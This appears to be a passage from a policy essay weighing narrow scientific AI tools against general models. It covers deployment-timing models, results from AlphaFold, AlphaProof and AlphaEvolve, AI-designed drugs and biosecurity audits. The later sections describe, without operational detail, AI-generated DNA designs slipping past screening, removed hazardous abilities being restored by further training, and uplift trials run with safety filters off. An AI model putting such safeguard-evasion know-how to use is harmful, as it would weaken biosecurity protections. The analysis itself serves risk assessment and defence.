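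In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to others, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. They consider a "regulatory sandbox" that allows the technology in less dangerous sectors and bans it in the others until a set date. For example, a regulator could allow a general chatbot in shops but not in power stations. This is the closest these models come to an argument about sequence, but it concerns the order in which a technology is used rather than the order in which different kinds of system are developed.

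Their case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans changes this. In Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), there are two periods, and people discover a harm only if they use AI in the first. Full use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d. If people can stop using it, full adoption at the start is worthwhile when

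b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b > 0

where δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result now. The last is the benefit of carrying on if no harm has appeared. Take d = 5b and δ = 0.9. Without any learning, AI is worth adopting only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20%. With learning from use, adoption is worthwhile up to about 32%, because people are also paying to find out.

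When adoption can't be reversed, an optimist in Gans's model should adopt AI more slowly, while a pessimist who would otherwise refuse it may benefit from trying it on a small scale. If laboratories can find the harms without public use, learning about them is no longer a reason to release AI early.

Hassabis partly agrees with Gans in his remark about needing millions of users. Gans thinks laboratory learning works best where the tests resemble real-world conditions, as with drugs, and worse where AI interacts with human behaviour. Researchers could test AlphaFold against protein structures that were already solved, but chatbots are much more like Gans's difficult case. A policy of releasing only narrow tools would therefore postpone learning about the systems that researchers most need to observe in public use.

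However, Gans is mainly concerned with harms that society can survive and correct, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. If the harm is an engineered pandemic or a loss of control, the first warning may be the catastrophe itself, so learning from use helps only if smaller accidents come first. Gans also finds, in an NBER working paper, that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That result has a similar limit, because a developer can't compensate people for a catastrophe that ends the world.

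Gans also recommends funding several lines of research at once, because by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that switching is impractical. This supports continued spending on narrow tools, or on something like Bengio's Scientist AI, whether or not anyone slows general systems down.

### What waiting costs

People die while they wait for cures, and Nick Bostrom tries to measure this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would raise this to about 1,400 years by ending ageing. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If it added only 20 years, the chance would have to be below about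 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the starting risk p₀ at a rate k, the best time to launch is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

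| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays of ten or twenty years, like the ones Hassabis had in mind, are the best choice only when the risk is high and safety progress is moderate or slow. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, unless the risk is extreme, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast.

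Bostrom also expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the actual system, because they can then probe it and use it in their own work. He therefore favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is nearly the opposite of spending a decade on narrow tools first.

But Bostrom also describes a case that supports Hassabis's view. If it became clear that ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of specialised AI, would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting would do much less harm, and launching in 50 years might make sense. Bostrom doubts that treatments would arrive so quickly, because clinical trials take time. He also points out that specialised AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, which would make waiting more dangerous.

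In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. A commenter on Bostrom's paper said its calculation had close to zero relevance for policy because it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the calculation's moral standpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. The standpoint matters a great deal because it gives no weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

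Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, instead considers humanity's survival, weighing the risk of launching against the background risk of other catastrophes during the wait. Suppose the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by about a tenth each year, and a successful launch ends the background risk. The wait that gives humanity the best chance of survival is then about 23 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, but only about one year if it is 1%. With the same launch risk, Bostrom's formula favors launching immediately. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree by decades about when to launch, depending on whose lives they count and how high they think the background risk is.

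In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) also argue that stopping technological progress is not safe. They argue that if a dangerous technology already exists, further progress may bring protection against it and may make societies rich enough to spend more on safety. Faster progress also shortens the time spent at each stage. A stage with a 0.1% yearly risk carries a total risk of about 10% if it lasts a century and about 5% if it lasts fifty years. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

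Faster progress can also create danger directly, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) acknowledge in an earlier version. If doubling the speed of experiments more than doubles the yearly danger, total danger rises. The acceleration in that version is "sector-neutral", meaning that it speeds up everything equally, so the model gives no argument against speeding up vaccines while holding back autonomous agents. In a forum discussion of the original model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, objected that a country may build dangerous technology, however rich it is, because it fears being conquered by a country that does.

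### A worked example

A small calculation can put the race and the delay together. It is an illustration, and none of the numbers in it are estimates.

Suppose a developer could release a general system now, with a risk r of catastrophe. Waiting D years while safety research continues would reduce the risk to r × e^(−kD). But with probability q, a less careful rival releases a system first, with a higher risk R. The risk with delay is then

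q × R + (1 − q) × r × e^(−kD)

and delay helps only if this is less than r, which means

q < r(1 − e^(−kD)) / (R − r × e^(−kD))

If r is 10%, R is 20%, k is 0.1 and D is ten years, the delay cuts the developer's own risk from 10% to about 3.7%, and the threshold is 6.3 / 16.3, or about 39%. Waiting lowers the total risk to about 7% if the rival has a 20% chance of arriving first, but raises it to about 13% if that chance is 60%.

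Hassabis's version would fill those ten years with narrow tools, which might bring dangers of their own. If they add one percentage point of risk, the threshold falls to 5.3 / 16.3, or about 33%. Changing the other inputs one at a time gives:

| Change | Delay helps if q is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 39% |
| Rival's risk is 15% | 56% |
| Rival's risk is 40% | 17% |
| Safety progress half as fast (k = 0.05) | 28% |
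| Safety progress twice as fast (k = 0.2) | 46% |
| Delay of 5 years | 28% |
| Delay of 20 years | 46% |
| Both developers' risks halved | 39% |

The overall level of risk doesn't affect the threshold, as long as the narrow tools add no risk. Someone who thinks the danger is 1% and someone who thinks it is 10% should give the same answer if they agree that the rival is twice as dangerous as the first developer. The rival's carelessness matters most, and delay can't make things worse if the rival is only as dangerous as the first developer. But if the rival is twice as dangerous and more likely than not to arrive first, no delay helps, even with perfect safety research.

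The tolerable total chance of being overtaken rises with the length of the delay, but the tolerable chance each year falls. For a ten-year delay, the 39% total is equivalent to a rate of about 4.9% a year. The rate is 6.6% for a five-year delay and 3.1% for a twenty-year delay.

At a rate of 4.9% a year, the rival would take about twenty years to arrive on average. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. With that lead, a company that waited ten years on its own would almost certainly fail the test, unless its rivals were about as careful as it was. An agreement that held rivals back might pass, as might a short pause at the right moment. If having the finished system let researchers do ten years of safety work in six months, the threshold would again be 39%, but the rival would have only six months to catch up.

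The example favors immediate release in one respect, because it assumes that releasing first removes the danger from the rival. In practice, the rival may release its system anyway, and then releasing first helps much less. On the other hand, the example leaves out the people who die waiting for cures, which favors delay.

### Narrow tools that speed up or protect

None of these models includes narrow tools that make general AI easier to build, although AlphaTensor's faster matrix multiplication shows how that could happen. In the worked example, if the rival has a 4% chance of arriving each year, its chance of arriving first over ten years is about 33%, and delay cuts the total risk from 10% to about 9%. If the narrow tools do no harm themselves but speed the rival up by half, to 6% a year, that chance rises to about 45%, and delay increases the total risk from 10% to about 11%.

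Narrow tools could also have the opposite effect. Suppose the delay gives people time to build better vaccines and more secure software, and these halve the harm from any later release, including the rival's. The rival's risk then falls from 20% to 10%, so even if it is certain to arrive first, the outcome is no worse than releasing at once. This is the strongest form of differential technological development in the example, but the protections must be in place before the rival arrives, and most of them will not exist yet if it arrives in the second year.

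## Narrow and general systems compared on scientific work

Ten or twenty years of waiting would be easier to accept if narrow tools kept producing good science in the meantime. Specialised systems have been tested for longer in structural biology than in mathematics. The leading tools for predicting protein shapes are still specialised, but in mathematics general models overtook the specialised ones within about a year. Medicine, the benefit Hassabis mentions most often, depends on much besides AI.

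### Proteins and DNA

AlphaFold's blind test in 2020 was CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. It had 146 entries that year, and Jumper and colleagues give results for 87 protein domains, the parts of a protein that fold as units. Measured over all atoms, not just the backbone, AlphaFold's error was 1.5 ångströms, compared with 3.5 for the best alternative. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the contest, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that AlphaFold's models were often essentially indistinguishable from the experimental structures.

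The contest proteins might have happened to suit AlphaFold, so Jumper and colleagues also ran it on 3,144 protein chains newer than anything in its training data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, somewhat worse than in the contest but still very good. AlphaFold's confidence scores correlated fairly well with its actual accuracy (0.76), which helps biologists decide whether to trust a prediction or spend months on an experiment.

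In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with his Google colleague James Manyika, Hassabis explained why proteins suit this kind of AI. He looks for problems with an enormous number of possible answers, a clear objective, and either enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which answers are plausible. An average protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many to try one by one. Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over thirty or forty years, which he called "just about enough data". AlphaFold needed those decades of laboratory work, so money alone would not have produced it much earlier.

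DeepMind released its 200 million protein structure predictions in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. According to Isomorphic Labs, people in more than 190 countries have used the database. This benefit did not require releasing a chatbot, which is good evidence that narrow tools can be very useful on their own.

Specialised AI for biology has kept advancing since then. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts how a cell uses it, such as how active each gene is and how the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA copies. To judge a mutation, researchers run the normal and altered sequences and compare the predictions. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that it matched or beat the strongest outside models in 25 of 26 tests of this kind. Over 98% of the genetic variation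 observed in people lies outside the DNA that codes for proteins, where a tool for predicting protein shapes is of little use.

AlphaGenome is still much less reliable than AlphaFold. Avsec and colleagues compared its predictions with measurements for 17,675 variants that change how active a gene is. The rank correlation was 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. It fell to 0.10 when they ranked variants only by the size of the change, ignoring whether activity rose or fell. So the system predicts the direction of a variant's effect much better than its size.

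AlphaGenome's design is also relevant to the claim that developers can separate narrow AI from general AI. Earlier DNA models tended to do either one task very well or several less well. SpliceAI, for instance, predicts only where cells cut RNA, and broader models could perform worse at that task. AlphaGenome does many tasks and usually outperforms the specialized models too, but a rule that allowed only single-task systems would have excluded it.

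To design drugs, chemists need to know how a protein and a small molecule fit together. AlphaFold 3 predicts this, but it can struggle with molecules unlike those in its training data. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs presented a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). It placed the molecule correctly in about half of the least familiar test cases, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on familiar cases. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. Isomorphic Labs found it more accurate at this than the standard physics-based methods, at a fraction of the cost.

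These comparisons were against other biology models or physics calculations, so they show that specialised tools keep improving, but not how far behind a general model would be at predicting the same coordinates. A general model may not need to predict the coordinates itself, because it can run AlphaFold and read the output. Even Isomorphic Labs, the company built on AlphaFold, now puts agents on top of its specialised models. Its funding announcement of November 2026 describes them as agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

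### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem and AlphaProof attempted the rest. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It trained by attempting huge numbers of problems and learning from the proofs that Lean verified, much as AlphaZero learned from the games it won.

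The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the systems had more time than contestants get, taking up to three days for some solutions.

A year later, general models reached gold. Google DeepMind's Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning, solved five problems for 35 points, and an experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Hassabis told Manyika that Deep Think converts each problem into a formal language and works on the proof until it is verifiably correct. But Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement said that the model worked in ordinary language from start to finish, within the students' time limit. If the announcement is right, the general model did not need the human translators or the proof checker used the year before.

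In 2026 general models moved from competition problems to research and proved conjectures that had been open for decades. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how waves concentrate. A version of the proof in Lean followed a day later. Lean, a very narrow program for checking proofs that was earlier used to train a specialised system, is now used to check a general system's work.

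Mathematics passes Hassabis's three tests at least as well as protein folding does. There are endless possible proofs, plenty of examples to learn from, and a program that can check whether a proof is correct. A narrow tool can evidently work in a field that passes the tests, but it may not stay ahead of general systems.

One likely reason for the difference is that mathematicians write their methods down. A general model learns these methods from textbooks and papers, whereas the positions of atoms are measured with instruments and hardly appear in prose. Broad knowledge also helps because research problems often need ideas from several branches of mathematics. Developers can also reward a general model for correct answers, as they did with AlphaProof, so the specialist's main advantage was easy to copy.

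The 2024 systems also relied partly on general AI. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on, and AlphaGeometry 2 contained a Gemini-based language model. A laboratory that had put off building general models would have had to get its practice problems some other way, perhaps by paying mathematicians to translate them, which would have been possible but slow.

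### When a general model drives the search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a general model with a search for solutions to one problem at a time. The user supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores it. Gemini models suggest changes based on some of the best versions so far, and the second program scores each new version. Those that score well go into a pool of examples for later rounds. Gemini can make many bad suggestions without much harm, because the scoring program filters them out. The method works only where a computer can do the scoring, so it could shorten a calculation but not find out whether a drug helps patients.

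AlphaEvolve can be compared fairly directly with AlphaTensor, the specialised system for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. In 2022 AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only in an arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for ordinary real and complex numbers. So a general model with a good scoring program improved on AlphaTensor's result in the case most people care about.

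Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that assigns jobs across the company's data centres and recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip and made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

A 1% saving shortens a hundred-day training run by one day, which would not decide a race. But such gains can accumulate, and they are only a small part of what laboratories now get from using AI in their own research. Here Gemini helped make the next Gemini cheaper to train, with a method that works equally well on problems in pure mathematics. The earlier worry that a scientific tool might bring general AI closer is therefore no longer hypothetical.

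AlphaEvolve, however, needs a model that can read and write code, so it is not a narrow tool. Under Hassabis's plan to build narrow tools first, the laboratory could still have built it, because it would have had a general model in private. Outsiders would have seen a better chip and a faster way to multiply matrices, both of which look harmless and narrow. Keeping general AI development slow would have required limiting what the laboratory did with its unreleased models, which is much harder than checking the products it sells.

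### From a protein's shape to an approved drug

A predicted protein structure helps early in developing a medicine. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to the disease. AlphaFold can predict the target's shape, but not whether blocking it will help patients. Chemists then look for a molecule that binds tightly to the target, leaves other proteins alone, reaches the right part of the body and stays there long enough to work. IsoDDE is mainly a tool for this stage.

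After that, the company tests the molecule in cells and animals and asks a regulator for permission to try it in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these figures for the human trials, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Trial | People | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
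| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe in many people? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the last column gives about 6 or 7 successes for every 100 drugs that start. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a similar approval rate of about 7.9% for drugs that enter phase 1. The whole process takes 10 to 15 years from choosing a target, and the clinical part takes a median of 8.3 years, including gaps between trials. Even if AI could do all the earlier work in an afternoon, a typical drug would still take more than eight years to reach patients.

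### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis presented at that year's meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which counted 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1, and only eight had completed phase 2. AIAIAI.FYI describes three of the most advanced candidates:

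| Drug | Condition | Position | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA review. In two trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11–13% on placebo | Decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 since September 2026, with about 320 patients | October 2029 |
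| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials, planned for 786 people each | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

Zasocitinib looks like a good psoriasis drug. It also beat Sotyktu, an existing pill that works on the same protein. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 14% on Sotyktu.

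People disagree about how much credit AI deserves for the drug. Graham Heap of Takeda told Dermatology Times that AI lets researchers design and screen far more compounds and find one that fits the target as well as possible. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds for a known target. Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

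The label fits rentosertib better, because researchers used generative AI to identify both its target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. In a phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3. This is encouraging because the disease normally makes the lungs worse, but the trial had only 71 patients, divided among several groups, and lasted 12 weeks.

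Other candidates have failed or stalled. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes limited efficacy in Recursion's trials of REC-994, and a 30% cut in BenevolentAI's workforce after its lead drug disappointed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics had identified with AI, got no further than an early trial. DSP-1181 passed its first safety test, but its developers dropped it after phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* uses it as an example of how a fast start does not guarantee success. Most conventional drugs fail as well, so these cases show only that using AI has not removed the usual risk of failure.

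Isomorphic Labs has raised more than $7.7 billion in total but had not moved any drug into clinical trials by 17 November, according to Pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). The company reports good laboratory results but has not said which drug it will test first, or when. If it started phase 1 in 2027 and took the median time, its first medicine would arrive around 2035.

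### Why better molecules have not meant faster cures

The most widely cited evidence on success rates comes from Jayatunga and colleagues. *Redefining drug discovery* reports their finding that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 were successful. That is 87.5%, compared with a historical range of 40–65%. In phase 2, which included even fewer drugs, the success rate was about 40%, much the same as for other drugs.

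*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether the body tolerates it and how long it lasts there, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps people with the disease, so even a perfectly designed molecule fails if the target is wrong.

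Even the phase 1 advantage may be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results came from the companies themselves, and that "AI-discovered" can mean AI was used in anything from one step to the whole process. The sample was also only 24 molecules, so two more failures would have lowered the success rate to 79%.

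Even if the phase 1 advantage is real, the FDA's figures imply that raising the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 88% would increase the number of successful drugs only from just over 6 in every 100 to 8. Doubling the phase 2 rate would increase it to nearly 13. Choosing the right target therefore matters much more than designing a better molecule for it. It would also save more money, because ProMarket attributes most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new drug to trials and the failures within them, rather than to discovery.

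Hassabis hopes that AI will eventually help with the biology too. He told Manyika that he has dreamed for over twenty years of a "virtual cell", a simulation realistic enough that scientists could do most of their exploring on a computer and confirm the results in the laboratory. AlphaFold 3 models how molecules interact in pairs, but a living cell has long chains of interactions among many molecules. He suggests modelling one such chain next, then perhaps a yeast cell. A virtual cell would still be a narrow tool. If it could predict which targets matter, it might improve the phase 2 figures, which have barely changed.

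But it would not remove the need for trials. Doctors can't tell whether a drug slows a chronic disease until enough time has passed for the disease to get worse in patients who aren't taking it. In rentosertib's phase 3 trial, each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year, and more computing power can't shorten that period.

### What narrow-first would have cost, field by field

Structural biology and genomics would apparently have lost little if narrow systems had been developed first. AlphaFold and its database came before the race to release chatbots, and the systems that have improved on them are also specialised. Biologists might have lacked some convenient help with coding and reading papers, but they would still have had their main tools, including any that someone could misuse.

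Developing narrow systems first would probably have slowed progress in mathematics considerably. Specialized systems finished one point short of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, while two years later general models were settling questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Algorithm design and software improvement would probably have slowed too, since AlphaEvolve's success depends on a model that can program. Narrow systems also have very little to train on when the work has no simulator or clear score. One example is deciding which question is worth asking, which Hassabis considers the hardest part of science.

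These judgements are based on systems built with the money and staff available at the time, so they do not show what a differently funded field would have produced. After ChatGPT, investors and researchers shifted towards general models, and nobody knows what AlphaProof would have become with ten years of that support. The comparison may also favour the narrow tools, which run on chips that have improved quickly partly because companies wanted to train chatbots. Without that demand, AlphaGenome might have come later or been smaller.

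Medicine is the hardest case to judge. The three late-stage drugs all came from specialised design software, so holding back general models would probably not have prevented any of them. But if general AI would one day find cures that narrow tools can't, starting ten years later would delay those cures by ten years, and the eight years that trials take would not reduce that delay. How much patients would lose depends mostly on whether general models turn out to be better at choosing targets. Drugs that start phase 2 over the next few years should give the first real evidence.

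## Tests and incidents: the dangers of each kind of system

Drug designers need software that can tell harmful molecules from harmless ones, and someone who wants to hurt people could use the same software. So the claim that narrow tools are less dangerous than general systems needs checking, even for tools as useful as AlphaFold's successors. Researchers have catalogued narrow biological tools and scored the harm each might do if misused, while for general models they have run trials with volunteers. Most of this work concerns biology because a successful biological attack could spread far beyond its first victims.

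### Audits of biological tools

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites two audits. In the first, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In the second, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard. These percentages depend on which tools the auditors counted.

The first audit is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) reports that the team found 1,131 tools, 890 by searching the scientific literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through a targeted search. The tools fell into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. The team shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, then picked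 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

They scored each of the 57 tools on those capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the results. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, the capability grades ran from "very low" to "critical", depending partly on which properties of a pathogen a tool could help to alter. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

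The 23% is 13 of the 57 tools, and the 61.5% is eight of those 13. If the developers of one of the eight had kept part of it private, the second figure would have been 54%. The team chose the 57 for being advanced, so the share of dangerous tools among all 1,131 may not be 23%. Availability also counted towards the score, which made open tools more likely to end up in the red group.

Even so, finding 13 advanced tools of high concern is not reassuring, and the field is growing quickly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counts slightly fewer tools in total (1,107) and reports that developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the 57 tools in the closer study, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

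A red score is an expert judgement about what a tool might contribute to an attack, and does not mean that anyone has successfully used the tool to do harm. Zakaria recommends that researchers urgently test the priority tools in more depth. Bengio and colleagues mention some direct demonstrations, including a program for making molecules less toxic that researchers easily adapted to make them more toxic. They also describe a biological model that generated a substantially new virus, which infects bacteria rather than people.

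Other researchers are more sceptical. A National Academies report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), concluded that biological models were still limited in predicting how pathogens cause disease. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on both language models and biological tools and judged it to be at an early stage. AI-generated designs often fail, so an attacker would need a laboratory and the skill to test them. That limits who could misuse a narrow tool, but it would hinder a state programme less than a lone amateur.

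### How many tools have safeguards

The second audit is *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, who work with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. They collected over 360 biological models, prioritising recent ones at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% had any safeguard, though the most capable models tended to have more.

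Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* updates this with 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI searched academic databases for papers that introduced such models, then used language models to filter the roughly 34,000 results and extract the details. Staff reviewed the 72 most notable models by hand and checked every model that appeared to have safeguards. Overall, 3.2% of the models had safeguards. Among the leading general-purpose language models, 95% had them, compared with 1.4% of all the other models (about 17).

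The true figure for narrow tools may be somewhat higher, because staff checked the safeguards that the software found, but for most papers nobody checked for safeguards it had missed. Many of the tools may not need safeguards. About half of even the advanced tools in the Global Risk Index required no immediate action, and a safeguard on a program that predicts how well an enzyme tolerates heat, for example, would protect nobody. The greater worry is that the 13 red tools may not be among the few that have safeguards, and the published figures do not show whether they are.

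One reason for the difference is who builds the tools. A few large companies make the leading general models, and they now routinely test them for dangerous biological abilities before release. Universities build most of the biological models, and academics usually publish their work so that others can check and reuse it. Most biological models are also small, and training even the largest takes about a hundredth of the computing power used for a leading general model. Aguirre's caps on computation would therefore leave almost all of them unrestricted, including the red ones.

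### How well the safeguards hold

A developer can restrict access to a tool, as Google DeepMind has done by sharing its protein-design system AlphaProteo only with selected researchers. This works only while the developer keeps the model's weights secret, because nobody can take back copies of the weights once they are public.

Some developers of biological models leave hazardous data out of training. This protection is built into the model, but if the weights are published, others may be able to undo it with further training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which researchers recovered the missing ability by training a model further on the kind of data its developers had left out. Epoch AI gives the same warning about open weights in general. Leaving data out still has some value if the data are hard to get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026)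 therefore proposes legal and technical controls on a small class of especially sensitive data, on the grounds that biological data are expensive and take expertise to produce, while AI is becoming available to everyone.

DNA suppliers provide another check, because a design can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Many researchers order their DNA from specialist companies, which can screen the orders for dangerous material. Screening would work equally well whether a narrow tool, a general model or a person had produced the design. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers got some AI-generated designs past the screening software while keeping harmful features. The discovery led to better detection methods. The software will presumably need more such fixes as design tools improve, and suppliers have to install them.

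General models mostly rely on filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Only one or two of the roughly 17 specialised models with safeguards use such filters. But Epoch AI did not assess how well any of the safeguards worked. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation that tested new OpenAI models before their release in 2026, said it was unsure whether a determined user could get around the protections, and did not check this systematically. The general models are much better protected than the narrow tools on paper, and probably in practice too, but nobody has measured by how much.

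### Trials with novices

Uplift is how much a tool improves someone's performance at a harmful task. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills and compare people who have the AI with people who have only the internet.

The largest such trial in a real laboratory took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks on tasks related to producing a virus,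 without instructions or outside help. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Three of the tasks made up the main test. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. This result shows no uplift, but it is only weak evidence against uplift because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with tasks this hard, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

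The partial results favour AI slightly. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. On one fairly routine task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it is less reliable than the test they had planned.

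The volunteers were not very impressed by the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, apparently because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to find the models less helpful, while people without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped. Heavier users of AI did no better than lighter users on the one task with enough successes to compare.

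The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted without AI, the novices with AI scored higher than the experts. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so novices might have done better still by copying the models' answers.

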